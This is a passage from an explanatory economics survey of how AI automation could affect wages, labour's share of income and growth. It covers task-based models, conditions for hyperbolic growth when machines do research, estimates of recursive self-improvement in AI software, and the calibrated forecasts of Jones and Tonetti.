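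A fixed factor removes the protection that the long tail gives workers. If minerals or other irreproducible inputs receive 10 percent of income, wages in the business-as-usual scenario peak after about 10 years, and workers are no longer scarce after 25, because diminishing returns stop capital from accumulating while automation continues. But this result depends on A staying constant. If A improved by 1 percent a year, Hanson's land formula would allow capital to grow by up to 10 percent a year, far faster than the 1 percent at which the threshold rises, and workers could stay scarce.

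Korinek and Suh note that a human brain has finite computing capacity, which suggests that the tasks people can do have a maximum difficulty and that the tail therefore ends. An endless tail is easier to defend if societies decide, by law or custom, that judges, priests and lawmakers must be human.

The tail also doesn't protect everyone. If workers differ in the hardest task they can do, those whom the frontier has passed earn only A, while a shrinking group who can do harder tasks earns more and more. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the AI company Anthropic's research institute, finds a related split between occupations. In its most extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, but people still do the physical work. Output growth reaches 15 percent a year and the labour share falls from 60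 to 45 percent. Compared with a world without AI, wages end up 11.5 percent lower in cognitive jobs and 34 percent higher in other jobs, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. The scenario rests on an assumption about AI's pace, and the paper doesn't estimate how likely the scenario is.

### Wages at the price of computing

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, gives a different reason why some work might stay with people. He calls work a bottleneck if endless growth requires either ever more of it or an ever higher price for it, and supplementary if it can stay fixed while the rest of the economy grows. He suggests that food, energy, logistics and science may be bottlenecks, and that hospitality, the arts, design and customer support may be supplementary.

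He then assumes that from some date computers can do every kind of work with a finite amount of computing power, and that the economy's total computing power, Q, grows without limit. It follows that computers eventually do at least part of every kind of bottleneck work. If people alone did one kind, its supply would be fixed while output grew, so its price would rise until it exceeded the cost of having computers do it. Comparative advantage doesn't prevent this. Even if people specialised in the work they do relatively well, that work would become ever scarcer relative to everything else as Q grew, until it became profitable to use computers for it too.

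Once computers do some of every bottleneck, a worker is worth the computing power she saves. Suppose she can do one job that would take a computer 10 units of computing power a year and another that would take 50. She does the second, which frees 50 units for use elsewhere, and if each unit produces output worth A, her wage is 50A. If all work is a bottleneck, total output is

Y = A(Q + c₁L₁ + c₂L₂ + …),

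where L₁ is the number of people with the first skill and c₁ the computing power needed to replace one of them in the most demanding work they can do. Whatever the production function was before, people and computers now add to each other. Output grows at the rate of Q and wages stay at Ac, so labour's share of income tends to zero.

Supplementary work may stay entirely human, but its pay doesn't rise. If the wage exceeded the cost of computing the same work, firms would automate it. People keep these jobs because there are enough workers to hold the wage below that cost.

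Restrepo applies the same reasoning to work that seems to need a human touch. A computer that imitated the best therapists, knew the patient perfectly and was always available might use a vast amount of computing power, but he argues that few people would insist on a human. In other words, c is large but finite for therapy. If some customers refused a machine at any price, his assumption would fail, and the result would depend on how much they spent, as in Ray and Mookherjee's protected sectors.

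Restrepo gives figures for estimating how far off this limit is. He puts the economy's computing power at about 10²¹ operations a second and cites estimates between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁸ for one brain. Matching eight billion brains would therefore take 8,000 to 8 million times today's computing power, or 13 to 23 doublings. According to estimates that Trammell and Korinek cite, the computing capacity of Nvidia's chips has doubled about every ten months for six years. At that pace, the gap would close in 11 to 19 years. Until then, there would be too few computers to do most work, even if they were capable of doing all of it.

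But if Q kept growing at that pace and output grew as fast, the economy would also double every ten months. The recent growth of computing power came partly from buyers spending a larger share of income on chips, which they can do because information-processing equipment is still less than 2 percent of American output. Once computers produce nearly everything, that share cannot keep rising, and Q can grow only as fast as output and cheaper chips allow. Restrepo takes the growth of Q as given, so his model does not show how fast an automated economy would grow. In Korinek and Suh's model, machines are made from output, so the growth rate can be worked out from the model, though it depends on the saving rate and on A.

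### Where the two models part

Both models end with an economy in which output depends on the sum of what machines and people contribute, wages depend on what it costs to replace a person, and nearly all income goes to the owners of machines. In both, a lack of computing power or of knowledge about how to automate a task can delay automation. In Restrepo's compute-binding transition, the algorithms to do the work exist, but there is too little computing power to do all of it. Total wages rise continuously, though workers in particular occupations lose ground for a time as computers take over some of their tasks. Korinek and Suh's model is in this situation after the threshold, when b is high but firms still assign workers to tasks that machines can do. In the algorithm-binding transition, computing power is plentiful, and machines take over each task as soon as someone works out how to automate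 it. Wages jump up and down, and each group's wages fall suddenly when its last task is automated.

The papers disagree about whether people could keep a constant share of income because they assume different lists of tasks. Restrepo's list is finite and every task on it has a finite cost, so automation is eventually complete. Korinek and Suh's list has an endless tail, so people always do some work that the economy needs. But all tasks in their model are complements, which leaves no supplementary work that people could keep without holding back growth.

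Their results on wages seem to conflict more sharply. Korinek and Suh's workers end up earning 64 percent less than they did at the start, while Restrepo proves that total wages cannot be lower after AGI than before. His proof is that some workers could always leave, set up a zone without AGI and produce what they used to, so in a competitive economy they must already be earning at least that much.

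The two results are compatible because they start from different economies. Restrepo's economy starts with no computers, so workers who leave it need only their own labour. Korinek and Suh's starts with 4.6 units of capital per worker, and much of the present wage is due to that capital. Workers who left would have to rent machines at the new return of 50 percent instead of today's 16. With no capital (b = 0), Korinek and Suh's wage is A, the same as at full automation, so in that case their model satisfies Restrepo's theorem exactly. The theorem is therefore less reassuring than it sounds for workers who depend on equipment that other people own. Restrepo also says that it can fail if production needs other scarce resources, since workers who left would have to compete for them.

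### The final wage and what the data can show

Trammell and Korinek accept that faster automation can eventually lower wages but warn that Korinek and Suh's figure for the final wage depends on unobservable technology terms. The calibration assumes that a worker and a unit of capital are equally good at every task. Other assumptions fit the same data but give different final wages.

To see this at σ = 0.5, let one worker do as much as m units of capital in every task. Output is then

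Y = A/[b²/K + (1 − b)²/(mL)].

Data on output, capital, workers and income shares determine only two numbers, A/b² and Am/(1 − b)². There are three unknowns, A, b and m, so many combinations describe today's economy equally well. But these combinations give different returns on capital and different wages at full automation, when the return is A and the wage is Am. Each row of the table fits Korinek and Suh's starting data exactly.

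| Tasks automated today | Return on capital after full automation | Change in the wage | Long-run growth if people invest 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 22% | −17% | None |
| 50% | 34% | −42% | 0.1% |
| 61% (Korinek and Suh) | 50% | −64% | 5% |
| 80% | 87% | −91% | 16% |

If an economy has plenty of capital but has automated little, its machines must be poor substitutes for people, so full automation brings a modest return and barely lowers wages. If machines already do most tasks, they must be good at them, and full automation brings both rapid growth and a deep fall in wages. The table holds A and m constant, although AI good enough to do the last tasks would probably also improve machines at the others. Trammell and Korinek consider the initial rise in wages robust, because automation currently works like an improvement in labour. In Korinek and Suh's calibration, even this initial rise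 requires enough new capital to keep up with automation.

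## Machines in research as well as production

Almost every model so far has treated technology as coming from outside the economy. Korinek and Suh hold A constant, and Nordhaus's computers improve by a fixed 10 percent a year. But technology comes from research, which machines may also learn to do. More capital would then speed up technical progress, which would raise output, and people would invest part of the extra output in more capital. If this loop is strong enough, growth becomes hyperbolic.

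### The condition for hyperbolic growth

Growth models often describe research with an equation from a 1995 model by Charles Jones. Technology improves faster when more people do research, and more slowly the further it has already advanced, because people have made the easier discoveries. If capital does the research instead, the equation is

growth rate of A = c·A^(−β)·K^ξ, with c, β and ξ constant.

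β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and ξ measures how much a larger research effort helps. If ξ = 1 and β = 3, doubling the capital doubles the rate of progress, while doubling A cuts it to an eighth.

Output is Y = AK^α, with a fixed number of workers. Suppose that capital stays proportional to output. Then K is proportional to AK^α, which means that K^(1−α) is proportional to A, and K to A^(1/(1−α)). Putting this into the research equation gives

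growth rate of A, proportional to A^(ξ/(1−α) − β).

This is the hyperbolic equation from the first section, with φ = ξ/(1 − α) − β. Growth therefore accelerates without limit if

ξ/(1 − α) > β.

A 1 percent improvement in technology eventually raises the capital stock by 1/(1 − α) percent. The extra capital speeds up research by ξ/(1 − α) percent, but ideas also become harder to find, which slows research by β percent. If the two effects are equal, growth is constant. If the second is larger, growth fades unless the population grows.

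Aghion and colleagues published this condition with a proof whose last step was wrong, as a margin note by Jones acknowledges, and Trammell later supplied a correct one. The proof is harder than the derivation above because capital is proportional to output only while growth is constant. When growth speeds up, capital lags behind. To see that the lag doesn't change the condition, let T be the date at which output becomes infinite, and suppose that near T technology is proportional to (T − t)^(−a) and capital to (T − t)^(−k). Their growth rates are a/(T − t) and k/(T − t). The saving rule makes capital's growth rate proportional to AK^(α−1), since depreciation is negligible by then, and the research equation gives the growth rate of A. Matching the powers of (T − t) gives

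a = 1 + (1 − α)k and ξk − βa = 1, and hence k = (1 + β)/[ξ − β(1 − α)].

Capital grows only if k is positive, which requires ξ/(1 − α) > β again.

The lag changes the date substantially. Suppose ξ = 1 and β = 3. With today's α of about 1/3, the left side of the condition is 1.5 and the right side is 3, so the loop has half the strength it needs. It becomes just strong enough at α = 2/3. If machines do all the work in production and land receives 5 percent of income, α is 0.95 and the left side is 20, more than six times the right side.

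The table gives output growth in three economies that start with capital worth three years of output and technology improving by 1 percent a year. People invest 25 percent of output, and 5 percent of capital wears out each year.

| Year | α = 1/3, machines do all research | α = 0.95, A grows at a constant 1% | α = 0.95, machines do all research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.1% | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| 40 | 1.4% | 7.0% | 8.7% |
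| 60 | 1.1% | 8.5% | 15% |
| 80 | 1.0% | 9.9% | 38% |
| 100 | Under 1% | 11% | No solution |

In the last column, output becomes infinite after a little under a century. The proportional approximation puts that date about six years away, because it assumes that whenever technology improves by 1 percent, people have already built 20 percent more capital. The approximation gives the right condition but is not useful for forecasting.

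A constant population can sustain constant growth if ξ/(1 − α) = β. Capital would stop accumulating if research stopped improving technology, A, and progress would fade if capital stopped accumulating, because ideas would keep getting harder to find. Capital and output grow 1/(1 − α) times as fast as technology, or 1.5 times as fast if α is a third. Like AK growth, this growth path requires one exact combination of exponents. The economist Jakub Growiec has modelled growth that research capital and technology drive together.

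### Singularities with and without full automation

Aghion and colleagues sort the possible explosions into the Type I and Type II described in the first section. If machines take over all of goods production but A improves at a fixed rate, the result is Type I. If machines also do research, the result can be Type II, which is hyperbolic growth. Writers who predict a singularity often don't say which type they expect. Aghion and colleagues think that in 1993 Vernor Vinge was predicting a Type II event, while Ray Kurzweil's date of 2045 seems to mark the start of a Type I explosion.

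A Type II explosion does not need full automation if tasks combine as in Zeira's Cobb-Douglas model. Here α is the share of production that machines do, and ξ reflects their share of research. In one of Aghion and colleagues' examples, α, ξ and β are all one half. If a 1 percent improvement in technology raises output by 1 percent, the loop is twice as strong as an explosion requires, although people still do half the work in both production and research.

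This result depends heavily on the Cobb-Douglas form. If research tasks are weak links (σ below one), a single increase in automation raises the level of technology but not its long-run growth rate. Continuing automation does better. If machines take over a fraction x of the remaining research tasks each year, the effect, as in production, is the same as if the number of researchers grew at x/(1 − σ). Technology then grows at

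x/[(1 − σ)β] when ξ = 1 and the number of researchers is constant.

With σ = 0.5, β = 3 and x = 1 percent, that is growth of 0.67 percent a year forever, with no explosion and no population growth.

Aghion and colleagues' fourth example separates cognitive from physical tasks. An AI that improves itself could reach unlimited ability at cognitive tasks in finite time, if its rate of improvement rises with its ability. Physical tasks would still limit output, so growth in the wider economy would explode only if the AI could also speed up inventions for physical tasks. They suspect that natural laws limit such inventions. Thermodynamics, for example, limits how much of a fuel's heat a power plant can turn into work, however intelligent the AI is.

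### Automating research alone

Suppose that machines can do research before they can do most other work. Capital and labour are still gross complements in production, so in the long run output is roughly proportional to AL, and extra machines don't raise it. A 1 percent improvement in technology now raises output and capital by only 1 percent, instead of 1/(1 − α) percent, and the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(ξ−β). Hyperbolic growth therefore requires the stricter condition

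ξ > β.

If ξ is a third of β, the loop has a third of the required strength, and growth again depends on population growth. With human researchers whose number grows at rate n, technology grows at ξn/β in the long run. With machine researchers, capital grows at the rate of technology plus n, so the long-run growth rate of technology is ξn/(β − ξ). For n = 1 percent, automating research raises technological progress from 0.33 to 0.5 percent a year.

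These long-run rates leave out what may be a large temporary effect. Trammell and Korinek estimate that if AI software were as capable and efficient as a human brain, the Nvidia chips in existence in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. Research effort could then rise many times over before the economy ran short of chips or the people needed to make them. If ξ is a third of β, the research equation implies that a tenfold rise in effort eventually makes technology about 2.2 times as productive as it would otherwise be. Even this limited gain might include the inventions that automate production, after which the weaker condition ξ/(1 − α) > β applies.

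### How quickly ideas get harder to find

Both conditions depend on the ratio ξ/β, the return to research. Economists estimate it by dividing the growth rate of technology by the growth rate of research effort. This works when technology improves at a constant rate while research effort grows, because the benefit of the extra effort then exactly offsets the growing difficulty of research, so ξ times the growth rate of effort equals β times the growth rate of technology. An industry whose productivity grows by 2 percent a year while its research effort grows by 6 percent has a return of a third.

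That is about the figure Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found in 2020, according to Trammell and Korinek. Growth in the richest economies has been roughly constant for over a century while the number of researchers has grown greatly. Lorenz Ekerdt and Kai-Jie Wu argue that this estimate understates the return to research, because average researcher ability declined as a larger share of the population went into research. Correcting for this, they get about three fifths. The corrected figure suits AI well, because a laboratory can run many copies of its best model without lowering average ability.

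Individual industries can have much higher returns to research. Semiconductor efficiency has doubled about every 18 months with a research workforce that grew a fifth as fast, which implies a return of about 5. For AI software, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson found that the computation needed for many tasks has roughly halved each year. The number of AI researchers has grown a little more slowly than software efficiency, so the return is above 1.

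The table shows the strength of the loop if machines do all the research. Growth is hyperbolic when the figure is above 1.

| Source of the estimate | Return to research | Production limited by labour | α = 1/3 | α = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bloom and co-authors, whole economy | 1/3 | 0.33 | 0.5 | 6.7 |
| Ekerdt and Wu, whole economy | 3/5 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 12 |
| Eth and Davidson, AI software | Above 1 | Above 1 | Above 1.5 | Above 20 |
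| Semiconductors | 5 | 5 | 7.5 | 100 |

The last two rows describe what would happen if all technology were like software or chips. Most technology isn't, so the first two rows are the better guide to the economy as a whole. The industry figures are probably too high even for those industries. Chip makers may have benefited from discoveries elsewhere, and the comparison with staff numbers leaves out the rapidly growing supply of computers that AI researchers had for experiments.

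These estimates also all describe human researchers, so they may not hold for machines. People work as separate brains that exchange information slowly, so doubling their number less than doubles progress. Machines could combine into larger systems, which might raise ξ. Ajay Agrawal, John McHale and Alexander Oettl suggest that ideas may get harder to find partly because a human mind can consider only a few existing ideas together. If so, β would be lower for large AI models. Aghion and colleagues similarly distinguish the burden of learning what is already known, which a machine might avoid, from a shrinking stock of undiscovered ideas, which limits machines as much as people.

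### Loops that reinforce one another

In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues trace the idea that machines could improve themselves without limit to the mathematician Irving J. Good, who argued in the 1960s that a sufficiently intelligent machine could design better machines. Their growth model, in the working paper *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), links several research sectors, so that progress in one speeds up the others. It also includes a loop through the economy, in which higher output pays for more research.

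To see why linked sectors matter, suppose that the number of virtual researchers is proportional to the quality of AI software, multiplied by the quality of chips, multiplied by the number of chips. These researchers do all the research on both software and chips. If their number grows at the rate G, software improves in the long run at r_S × G and chips at r_H × G, where r_S and r_H are the returns to research in the two fields. With a fixed number of chips, the growth of the research workforce is the sum of the two improvements:

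G = (r_S + r_H)G.

Growth is steady only if the returns in the different fields add up to exactly one, and it accelerates if they add up to more. If software and chips each have returns of 0.6, growth in either field would slow down on its own, but together their growth is explosive because advances in each speed up research in the other.

If the number of chips grows with output, and virtual researchers also improve technology in the rest of the economy, the sum has a third term, r_A/(1 − α), where r_A is the return to research in the wider economy. This is the loop from the beginning of the section. The condition becomes

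r_S + r_H + r_A/(1 − α) > 1.

Partial automation can matter a great deal in a field with high returns. If research is Cobb-Douglas in its tasks and machines do 5 percent of chip research, which has a return of 5, chip research contributes 0.25 to the sum. Software research, with a return of 0.8, would fall short of the threshold alone, but adding the contribution from chips would bring the sum to 1.05, which is above the threshold.

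In a simple simulation that Davidson and colleagues calibrated to trends in AI progress, complete automation of software research and 5 percent automation elsewhere led to a singularity within six years. They find that bottlenecks don't overturn this result if machines take over the remaining tasks fast enough. The six years start once software research is fully automated, so the simulation doesn't predict when the singularity would happen. The result also depends on returns that economists have estimated only from human research.

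Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives separate probabilities that each of three loops could sustain accelerating progress by itself: about 50 percent for software, 65 percent for chip technology and 80 percent for chip production. These are judgements supported by qualitative arguments. The ordering makes sense because chip production comes closest to AK growth. Two identical factories make twice as many chips as one, while a second team of researchers may only repeat what the first one found. But the loop most likely to sustain acceleration is probably also the slowest, because factories take time to build.

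### Whether the loop already sustains itself

AI systems already write much of the code in AI laboratories, so the software loop has begun to operate. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, tried in September to measure whether it is strong enough to accelerate without growth in any other input, such as staff or computing power. They measure technology by algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the computation needed to train a model to a given ability. Ability itself they measure with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score based on benchmark tests. Three numbers, multiplied together, give the strength of the loop:

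1. The return to research. Algorithmic efficiency has about tripled each year, and so have research staff and the computing power for experiments, so the return is about 1.
2. The effect of efficiency on ability. Each doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index, or 6.5 points for each unit of its natural logarithm.
3. The effect of ability on research. This is the percentage by which one more point on the index raises research productivity.

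The loop sustains itself if the product is above one, so each point on the index has to raise research productivity by more than 1/6.5, or about 15 percent. Cunningham and colleagues estimate from engineers' reports of how much AI speeds up their work that the gain per point has been about 9 percent since coding agents appeared. That puts the product at about 0.585, too low for the loop to sustain itself. Progress driven by growing outside inputs is still about 2.4 times as fast as it would be without AI, since 1/(1 − 0.585) is 2.4. Cunningham and colleagues add that the gain per point has been rising, and they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

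The gap between 9 and 15 percent is smaller than the uncertainty in either number. Published estimates of algorithmic progress range from 1.5-fold a year for training small models to 10-fold for all stages of development. If research effort triples each year, a point on the index must raise productivity by 42 percent under the lowest estimate but by only 7 percent under the highest, which the loop would already exceed. However, the 10-fold estimate is recent, and research effort has probably also grown faster than threefold lately, which would mean a lower return for the same progress. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

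The 9 percent may be too high. Cunningham and colleagues suggest another way to calculate it, which is to multiply the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers by the value of better AI relative to more AI. Older estimates of the second factor range from 0.15 to 0.3. A figure of 9 percent would then require AI labour to take between 30 and 60 percent of research budgets, but Cunningham and colleagues assume that its share is still low compared with salaries and experiments. Either engineers overstate how much AI helps, or better AI is worth more than the older studies found. Nobody outside the laboratories knows the spending shares, which are among the first data that Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish.

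Even a loop that passed the threshold might not stay above it. Suppose a model's training consists of two processes that each take half the computation, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process infinitely efficient would only double overall efficiency, so progress would speed up for a while and then stall. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most where researchers can check results easily, for example when making existing code run faster. They distinguish the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad abilities that raise output elsewhere. Faster progress in the narrow abilities could be dramatic inside the laboratories and barely change GDP, much as in Aghion and colleagues' example of cognitive and physical tasks.

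The calculation leaves out feedback loops through the economy, partly because they are slower. More capable models earn more revenue, which pays for more chips and data. An AI company can benefit from this long before GDP changes, because it can buy more chips without greatly raising their price. Cunningham and colleagues' finding is therefore compatible with the simulated singularity, which adds these loops and starts with fully automated software research.

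### What could hold research back

All the conditions above assume that more research effort always speeds up progress, though by diminishing amounts. But some research has to happen in sequence, because an experiment may depend on the result of the one before, and adding laboratories does not shorten the sequence. Growth would then approach a maximum as effort increased. If today's researchers already achieve half of that maximum, replacing them with unlimited numbers of machines could only double the rate of technological progress. The long-run evidence fits this account too, since growth has stayed constant while the number of researchers rose. Trammell and Korinek note that the estimates identify the ratio ξ/β, but not whether both numbers are large or both are close to zero.

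They reply that the maximum itself may rise with technology. Faster chips shorten each step in a chain of calculations, and AI progress has already benefited from chips that do more of the work in parallel. Growth is still explosive if the maximum rises quickly enough, but they say we can only speculate about this today. The reply is stronger for software than for medicine, where the length of a trial depends on the patients.

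Another objection is that faster invention can make research unprofitable. In Schumpeterian growth models, a company pays for research because a successful invention gives it a monopoly until somebody invents something better. If inventions come faster, each monopoly ends sooner, and in the limit nobody earns back the cost of research. Aghion and colleagues work out a case in which machines do the first step of every invention and people do the second. Automating the first step shortens every monopoly, so companies pay for less human research, and growth can fall.

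This argument is about incentives, not technical possibility. It is weaker for research that governments fund, or for a company that expects to make the next invention itself. It also applies only to research. If these incentives hold technological progress to a constant rate while machines take over production, the economy becomes the AK economy of the robot models, where steady progress in A is enough for growth to accelerate without end.

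The need for data may be harder to get around. Much of what people know comes from doing things such as running a factory, treating patients or selling to customers. If AI needs records of such experience to improve, millions of virtual researchers would soon exhaust the existing ones, and progress would depend on how fast the economy produced more. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) also lists data and computing power for experiments among the inputs whose slow growth may limit software progress.

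A data bottleneck would weaken the loop. Trammell and Korinek point out that the scarcest input would then be proportional to output instead of computing power. Output rises with technology, so the loop would still exist, but if production requires workers, it would have to meet the strict condition ξ > β. The software route, with its much higher estimated returns, would no longer be available. How long the bottleneck lasts depends on how much AI can learn from each example. If people need about one ten-thousandth as much data as machines to learn a comparable skill, and machines' data needs continue to halve every year, as Eth and Davidson's review suggests they have, the gap would close in about 13 years.

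Natural resources could also stop the acceleration. If resources are gross complements to everything else, their share of income rises, which lowers α. If the return is a third, as Bloom and co-authors estimate, growth keeps accelerating until resources take a third of income, compared with less than 5 percent today. After that, growth slows even if machines do all the production and research, unless the research makes land and energy more productive fast enough.

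## Two calibrated forecasts: Jones and Tonetti, and Epoch AI's GATE

A feedback loop strong enough to make growth explode can still take a century to have a noticeable effect. To estimate when growth will accelerate, an economist has to give every quantity in the model a value, including the speed at which machines take over tasks. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, took most of their values from American data since 1950 and found that growth speeds up very slowly. The research institute Epoch AI built a simulator, *GATE* (2025), in which the speed of automation depends on how much computing power the economy builds. Jones and Tonetti list *GATE* among the models in which growth could become explosive.

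### Machines that improve faster than people

Jones and Tonetti start from the weak-links model of Aghion and colleagues, in which output combines many tasks with an elasticity of substitution σ below one. Leaving out the weights that make some tasks more important than others, the production function is

Y = Z[∫ Y_i^ρ di]^(1/ρ), with Y_i = m_iK_i + e_iL_i.

The integral runs over all tasks, m_i is the amount of task i that one unit of capital completes, and e_i is the amount that one worker completes. Z stands for everything else that raises productivity. Machines and people are perfect substitutes within a task, and firms use machines once m_i/e_i exceeds the ratio of a machine's rent to the wage. Here m and e grow at different rates in different tasks, whereas Aghion and colleagues held them constant.

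The list of tasks never changes. A tractor counts as a new way to till the soil, which people once did by hand and later with an ox. If tasks are complements, adding a truly new task could lower output, because it would be one more possible bottleneck.

Replacing a worker adds nothing to productivity at the moment it happens, because firms switch when the two costs are equal. The gain comes later. Suppose that a worker and a machine can each sort a load of parcels for $100. If the machine improves by 4 percent a year and the worker by half a percent, then after ten years, at unchanged rents and wages, the machine does the job for $68 and the worker for $95. Total factor productivity therefore grows at

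g_Z + g_e + θ(g_m − g_e),

where θ is capital's share of income and g_m and g_e are the average rates at which machines and people improve at the tasks they do.

Productivity in American private business grew by 1.2 percent a year from 1950 to 2023, and θ averaged 0.35. To find the gap g_m − g_e, Jones and Tonetti first calculated that the factor by which technology multiplies labour grew by 2.3 percent a year. Automation contributes x/(1 − σ) to this growth, where x is the fraction of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. With x = 1.7 percent and σ = 0.3, automation contributes 2.4 points, which leaves −0.1 for g_Z + g_e. Given this productivity growth and θ, machines must have improved about 3.6 points a year faster than people. Across five industries, the gap ranges from 3.2 points in agriculture to 9.5 in computers and electronics.

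These figures are lower bounds if the tasks that firms automate use at least as much labour as the average task that people still do. Jones and Tonetti defend this assumption with Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks people find hard, such as arithmetic, are easy to automate, while tasks people find easy, such as walking, are hard to automate.

The weakest number is x, which Jones and Tonetti estimated by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks of each industry and judge how far firms had automated each one in each decade. On these ratings, machines did 33 percent of private-business tasks in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. If x were half as large, the gap would fall from 3.6 points to 0.1, and the central finding would disappear. In their January draft, they called the ChatGPT estimates the "weak link" of the results and gave a gap of at least 5 points, which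 they lowered to at least 3 in the March draft.

The share of past growth credited to automation depends on the definition. Switching tasks to machines contributes nothing in itself. But if machines had kept improving and firms had never used them for more tasks than in 1950, at least 87 percent of productivity growth since then would not have happened. Better machines would have made the already automated tasks ever cheaper, and capital's share of income would have fallen to almost zero. The same calculation gives 57 percent with σ = 0.1. With σ = 0.5 it gives 134 percent, meaning that productivity would have fallen without automation. For individual industries, with automation frozen in 1987, the share ranges from 20 percent in computers to 57 percent in motor vehicles. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk the two economists gave in February, puts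 automation's contribution at around half.

### What infinite software is worth

Suppose that some tasks become free and unlimited. If people and firms spend a share s of income on them today, and the quantity of all other work stays the same, output rises by a factor of

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ)).

Software makes up about 2 percent of the American economy. With σ = 0.5 the exponent is one, so infinite software would raise output by about 2 percent. This is where Jones (2026) gets the rule, in the slides *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, that an infinite amount of a task raises GDP by the task's share of GDP. The rule holds only when σ = 0.5.

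| Tasks that become free | Share of income | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 2% | 1.005 | 1.009 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Cognitive work | One third | 1.11 | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| All work that people do | Two thirds | 1.32 | 1.60 | 3 | 27 |
| All tasks but a twentieth | 95% | 2.1 | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

At σ = 0.3, adding physical work to cognitive work raises the gain from 19 to 60 percent. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) also reports a gain of 19 percent, but there cognitive labour makes up half of all inputs. With that share, the formula gives 19 percent if σ is 0.2.

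These figures all leave out what displaced workers do next. If cognitive work were free, the people and equipment that now do it could move to the remaining tasks, and the exponent would become 1/(1 − σ). At σ = 0.3, the gain from free cognitive work would then be 78 percent instead of 19, and the gain from free software would be 2.9 percent instead of 0.9. This assumes that programmers and accountants would be as good at nursing or wiring as the people who do those jobs today, so the true gains lie between the two sets of figures.

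The best evidence that σ is low comes from computers. If σ were above one, their share of income should have grown as they got cheaper. Jones and Tonetti show that computers' share of private-business income rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent during the dot-com boom but has since fallen to 3.0 percent. They also argue that the measured elasticity between capital and labour is an upper bound on σ between tasks, because firms that face higher wages also automate more tasks. If so, σ would be at most 0.3, the average elasticity that Gechert and colleagues found.

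### The simulated futures

In their forecast, Jones and Tonetti assume that all improvement comes from new ideas. The economy invests 20 percent of its output in capital and spends another constant fraction on research, which produces ideas with the one-third return that Bloom and co-authors estimated. One percent more ideas makes machines 4.1 percent more productive and people 0.5 percent more productive. Because researchers use the same goods as everyone else, automation speeds up research as well as production.

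Jones and Tonetti ran their model under two assumptions about how fast machines improve. In one, machines keep improving at the rate they have in private business since 1950. In the other, which Jones calls "Moore's Law Everywhere", machines throughout the economy improve as fast as those in the computer industry. For each, they considered three long-run outcomes: people always keep 3 percent of tasks, the human share shrinks toward zero without reaching it, or machines eventually do every task.

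The table uses Jones's slides of 1 May 2026 where they have newer figures than the March draft. The marked points on the charts have no dates, so the table's dates for income are based on the intervals in the drafts.

| | Continuing the past | Moore's Law everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| Growth per person at the start (2020) | 2.0% | 4.7% |
| Later growth | 2.5% by 2075 (March draft) | 7.3% in 2030, 13% in 2040 |
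| Income in 2040 relative to a steady 2% trend | 1.04 | 3.2 |
| Later income relative to trend | 1.15 in 2060, 1.38 in 2080 | 23.5 in 2050 |
| Infinite income, if machines can do every task | Not within 75 years | Before 2060 (March draft) |

Nobody would notice the acceleration in the left-hand column for decades. If income is 4 percent above trend after twenty years, growth has averaged about 2.2 percent a year instead of 2, a smaller difference than the one between American growth before and after 1929. Income also follows nearly the same path under all three endings for about 75 years, although one leads to infinite income and another to growth of about half a percent a year, the rate at which people improve at the tasks they keep. So nobody could tell from this century's growth statistics which ending was coming.

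In the right-hand column, growth accelerates from the simulation's first year, 2020, but American productivity growth has stayed at its long-run average since then. The fast case has not begun, so its dates make more sense as numbers of years after it begins. If machines everywhere started to improve at the computer industry's pace in 2027, growth would reach 13 percent around 2047.

Weak links slow the acceleration even in this case. The March draft starts the case at 4.2 percent growth. From there, a simple hyperbolic equation with the same loop strength reaches infinity in a little over 22 years, but the full model takes about 40 because people still do some of the tasks for most of that time.

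### How close the loop is to the threshold

Jones and Tonetti calculate the strength of the feedback loop for the case in which the human fraction shrinks toward zero. When output grows by an extra 1 percent, so does research spending, and ideas grow by an extra third of a percent. That makes machines 1.4 percent better and people 0.17 percent better. Once the economy has automated more tasks and built more capital in response, income per person is 0.95 percent higher, so the strength of the loop is 0.95. Growth would be explosive if the strength were above 1. At 0.95, growth settles at 0.95n/(1 − 0.95), where n is population growth. This is 19 percent a year if the population grows by 1 percent a year, although the economy takes a very long time to get there. With computer-industry numbers, the strength is about 2.

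They also give a shortcut that uses only observable numbers,

strength ≈ [0.5 + x/(1 − σ)]/3,

where 0.5 percent is the yearly improvement of people at their tasks and 3 percent is the growth of total output. It makes the dependence on σ and x easy to see.

| Human tasks automated each year (x) | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85% (half the ChatGPT estimate) | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
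| 1.7% (private business) | 0.9 | 0.98 | 1.3 |
| 2% | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 4% (computers) | 1.8 | 2.1 | 2.8 |

At σ = 0.3, the loop becomes explosive when x exceeds 1.75 percent, and the estimate of x is 1.7 percent. Asking a language model about the tasks people did in 1957 can't measure automation precisely enough to distinguish the two. Jones and Tonetti put the loop's strength above 1 in their January draft and below 1 in March. Their forecasts for the coming decades changed little, with extra income in 2060 at 19 percent in January, 13 percent in March and 15 percent in May.

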